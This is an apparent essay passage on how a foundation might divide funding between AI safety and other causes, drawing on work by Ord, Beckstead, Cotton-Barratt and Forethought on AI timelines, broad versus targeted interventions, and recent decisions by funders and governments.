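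Moral uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose the foundation's director has 10% confidence in long-termism, under which the safety grant does 1,000 units of good and the drug does 5. The director has 90% confidence in a view that counts only the next few decades, under which the safety grant does 1 and the drug still does 5. Averaging over the two views gives about 101 for the safety grant and 5 for the drug, so the grant wins easily even though the director is fairly sure of a view that favours the drug. Beckstead shows in his thesis that, on some ways of averaging, even the slightest confidence in a theory with unlimited stakes determines the choice.

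His own response is to use different theories for different decisions, even if the theories are inconsistent, much as physicists use both general relativity and quantum mechanics. The director could instead split the budget between the views, with $30 million for safety and $270 million for the drug. This keeps all the money from going to one view, but it ignores how much is at stake on each. Splitting the budget this way seems reasonable if the director distrusts the 1,000, but would be strange if he or she believed it.

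The least controversial reason for people to do different work is that they have different skills. If AI safety has a weight of 7, malaria research has a weight of 1.9, and returns are constant, a malaria researcher should stay in her field if she is more than 3.7 times as productive there as she would be in AI safety. The world can therefore need more safety researchers and still need most malaria researchers to stay where they are. A foundation has less reason to specialise, because its money can pay for either kind of work, though its staff may know one field much better.

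### Early work and late work

People dividing effort between causes must also decide when to do the work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant problems. He concluded that people should begin by recruiting and setting strategy, then build up flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist research until later. Serial research might need an earlier start, but Ord was unsure how much earlier, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

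This plan relied on surveys in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected 25 to 35 years to prepare. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away.

That weakens the case for recruiting first, which relied on an hour of early recruiting producing perhaps a hundred hours of later work. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If the effect of an hour's recruiting grows at the same rate, it would take 21 to 48 years to reach a hundred hours, and would reach only 3 to 15 by 2038. Much of the specialist work that Ord wanted to postpone is therefore due now, though recruiting is still worthwhile if AI comes late.

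Cotton-Barratt added a reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. If AI comes early, only the few people working now can help, whereas many more will have had time to prepare if it comes late. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives after people have done 5 units of safety work, and an 80% chance that it arrives after 40. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit aimed at early arrival is worth 0.2/5 = 0.04, which is twice the 0.8/40 = 0.02 for a unit aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely.

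His full comparison, for AI within 20 years of 2015 against AI in the following 50, multiplied three ratios:

value of soon work / value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how well people can foresee what will help) × (later resources / soon resources).

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to give work on early arrival about 3.3 times the value of work on late arrival. In a second model, today's work attracts more work later, and a 1% boost to a field lasts until the solution is needed. This removes the advantage of having little time, and work on late arrival is then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

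These results depend heavily on which estimates are used. Each ratio had between five and eight estimates, and in the first model, combining the lowest ones gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting early arrival. He also gave a possible reason for this neglect, which is that anyone who spends 20 years preparing for something that had a 1% chance of happening will probably look foolish afterwards.

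Forethought's more recent analysis treats preventing an AI takeover and improving a future without one as separate goals. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The value of preventing a takeover depends partly on how good the future would be without one. Forethought's two researchers estimate that such a future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% better than in the 2045 one. Very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, and late arrival makes it more likely that an authoritarian government controls the technology. The researchers admit they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

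The best date to plan for depends on what someone can contribute. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on early arrival, because they can reduce the risk more if the technology comes soon. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, since new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. People trying to improve the future in other ways should probably plan for 2045, when there is a better chance that somebody has already prevented a takeover.

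This gives the foundation a strong reason not to design the whole safety grant for 2027. A new research group that hires its staff next spring could hardly affect what happens by December. But the foundation could set aside some money for existing teams that can test models and write emergency plans now. Forethought notes that such teams can move on to other problems if AI comes later, whereas a ten-year training programme would help little if AI came early.

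### Broad and targeted attempts

The same uncertainty affects how specific the work should be. In a 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead contrasted preparing for particular pivotal challenges with improving humanity's ability to handle whatever comes. The EA Forum reference page *Broad vs. narrow interventions* points out that this contrast mixes up two distinctions: how many paths the work can help through, and how many steps each path has. Promoting peace might reduce existential risk through countless paths, each with many steps. A bed net saves lives through one path with three steps: somebody distributes it, somebody hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes out.

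Several writers have used history to argue for broad work. Beckstead imagines a person in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to use them well. Designing one would be pointless, but teaching, or defending science against its enemies, might help. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in 1500 who fears for humanity's survival and so spends a lifetime studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter.

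The historical record gives some support to both sides. In a March 2025 comment on *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, Nick Laing noted that free markets and most scientific advances improved the future without anyone intending it. People who did set out to improve the future succeeded mostly by changing something concrete in their own time, such as a law. For example, chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them down. This was targeted work, but it addressed a danger scientists could already study, and it relied on broad progress in chemistry.

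History is also a biased sample, because we remember the scientists and reformers whose work lasted and have mostly forgotten the general efforts at moral improvement that came to nothing. The person in 1500 might have taught for 40 years without making the telephone arrive any sooner.

Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading, because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. Nobody in 1500 could have worked on those. This seems right, and his reply is stronger for AI now than when he made it, because safety researchers in 2026 can run experiments on working systems. The historical argument still applies to dangers that nobody has thought of.

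Ord also argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work, so even people who disagree about which is better overall should favour targeted work at the margin. The allocation example gave the same result with a ratio of only 20 to 1. But "broad work" covers everything from schools to particle physics, and a small part of it can be badly neglected. Suppose broad work consists of 100 equally important problems, each with a weight of 0.019 (1.9 divided by 100) and an average of 0.2 units of funding. If one of them receives only 0.002 units, its next dollar is worth 0.019/0.002 = 9.5, compared with 7 for targeted work. If a unit is $300 million, the foundation should give that problem about $1 million and spend the rest on targeted work. Finding better ways to choose which research to fund might be such a problem, because governments spend a great deal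 on research and little on testing how they choose it.

Beckstead has moved towards targeted work. In Wiblin's interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), he said he had once been waiting for a "secret argument", known to experts but never made publicly, that AI mattered less than it seemed, but he largely hadn't heard one. He also thought broad work was less neglected, since everyone who runs a company wants economic growth. His rule was that people who think the future is mostly unknown unknowns should do broad work, and people who think they can reasonably anticipate some dangers should do more to prepare for them.

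Wiblin objected that general tools also help people who do harm, and wondered whether most human activity might even be unintentionally harmful. He and Beckstead agreed that better values, forecasting and judgement are more likely to do good than faster growth. Beckstead still guessed that faster growth was good overall, partly because he expected it to reduce conflict.

Beckstead would also give different advice to the United States government than to a young person choosing a career. The allocation example suggests that a government should consider the right overall balance, including a good deal of broad work, because it controls so much of the total effort. One person or foundation adds so little that it should usually look for the largest gap.

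### What funders and governments have done

Beckstead gave that interview as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He said the funder chose among global catastrophic risks by asking how likely each was to derail civilisation, how much attention it already received and how much anyone could do about it. AI and biosecurity ranked highest. But the funder's biggest science bets included genetic methods of eliminating malaria, plant-based meat and better brain imaging, so it was not concentrating on one technology.

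It continued to fund both kinds of work in 2025. In February it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety, expecting to spend about $40 million. In March it announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress. In 2026 it changed the timing and content of its global health spending but did not abandon the cause. This approach is close to what a funder with billions of dollars should do, given diminishing returns and moral uncertainty. It is a weaker precedent for a foundation with $300 million, which can leave some gaps for others to fill.

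Other science philanthropists have concentrated their funding more. In November 2025, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg made Biohub the main focus of their giving. Biohub combines AI with laboratory biology, so they are betting on both AI and the measurements it needs, and treating the two as complements.

The American government has gone further in favouring AI over other fields. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, proposed cutting its own budget for the 2026 fiscal year by 57%, to $3.9 billion, while keeping spending on AI roughly level. This would have more than doubled AI's share of the budget, but Congress rejected most of the cut. In November 2025 the administration also launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade by applying AI to government laboratories'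 data.

The proposed cut had motives besides AI, and it would be a mistake to read it as a calculation that AI will soon replace chemists and astronomers. It would also be a poor way to act on that idea. Companies already spend heavily on AI, so public money for AI in general fills a smaller gap than it used to. The fields that stood to lose also produce measurements that AI can't work out on its own. For example, the National Science Foundation has helped pay for the Protein Data Bank, the archive AlphaFold was trained on. If the Genesis Mission speeds up data analysis, collecting good data will become more valuable, and the cut would have reduced that work.

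### Questions for judging a single project

The questions below start with those likely to save the most effort, since an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

1. **When would people start to benefit, and for how long?** If most of the benefit comes within three or four years, as with bed nets, AI makes little difference and the usual estimates of cost-effectiveness will do.
2. **Could AI do the whole job, including the trials, permits and distribution?** If it could do only part, estimate that part and the delay before its results reach people.
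3. **Would AI make the project more useful in the meantime?** A clinical trial network would probably gain, but a laboratory that designs drugs by hand probably wouldn't.
4. **Does the project change how the technology turns out?** Write down the steps by which it would, and the ways in which it could backfire. If nobody can name the steps, give the effect little weight.
5. **How much do others spend on this particular problem?** Count money for the same work, not for everything under the same heading, and ask what those funders would do if this grant didn't happen.
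6. **Who would do the work, and what would they do otherwise?** A grant that moves an excellent malaria researcher into mediocre safety research can do harm even if safety is the more important field.
7. **Would the decision be different if AI arrived in three years, or in thirty?** If not, stop refining the forecast. If so, look for a smaller grant that is worth making in both cases and would show whether to make the larger one.
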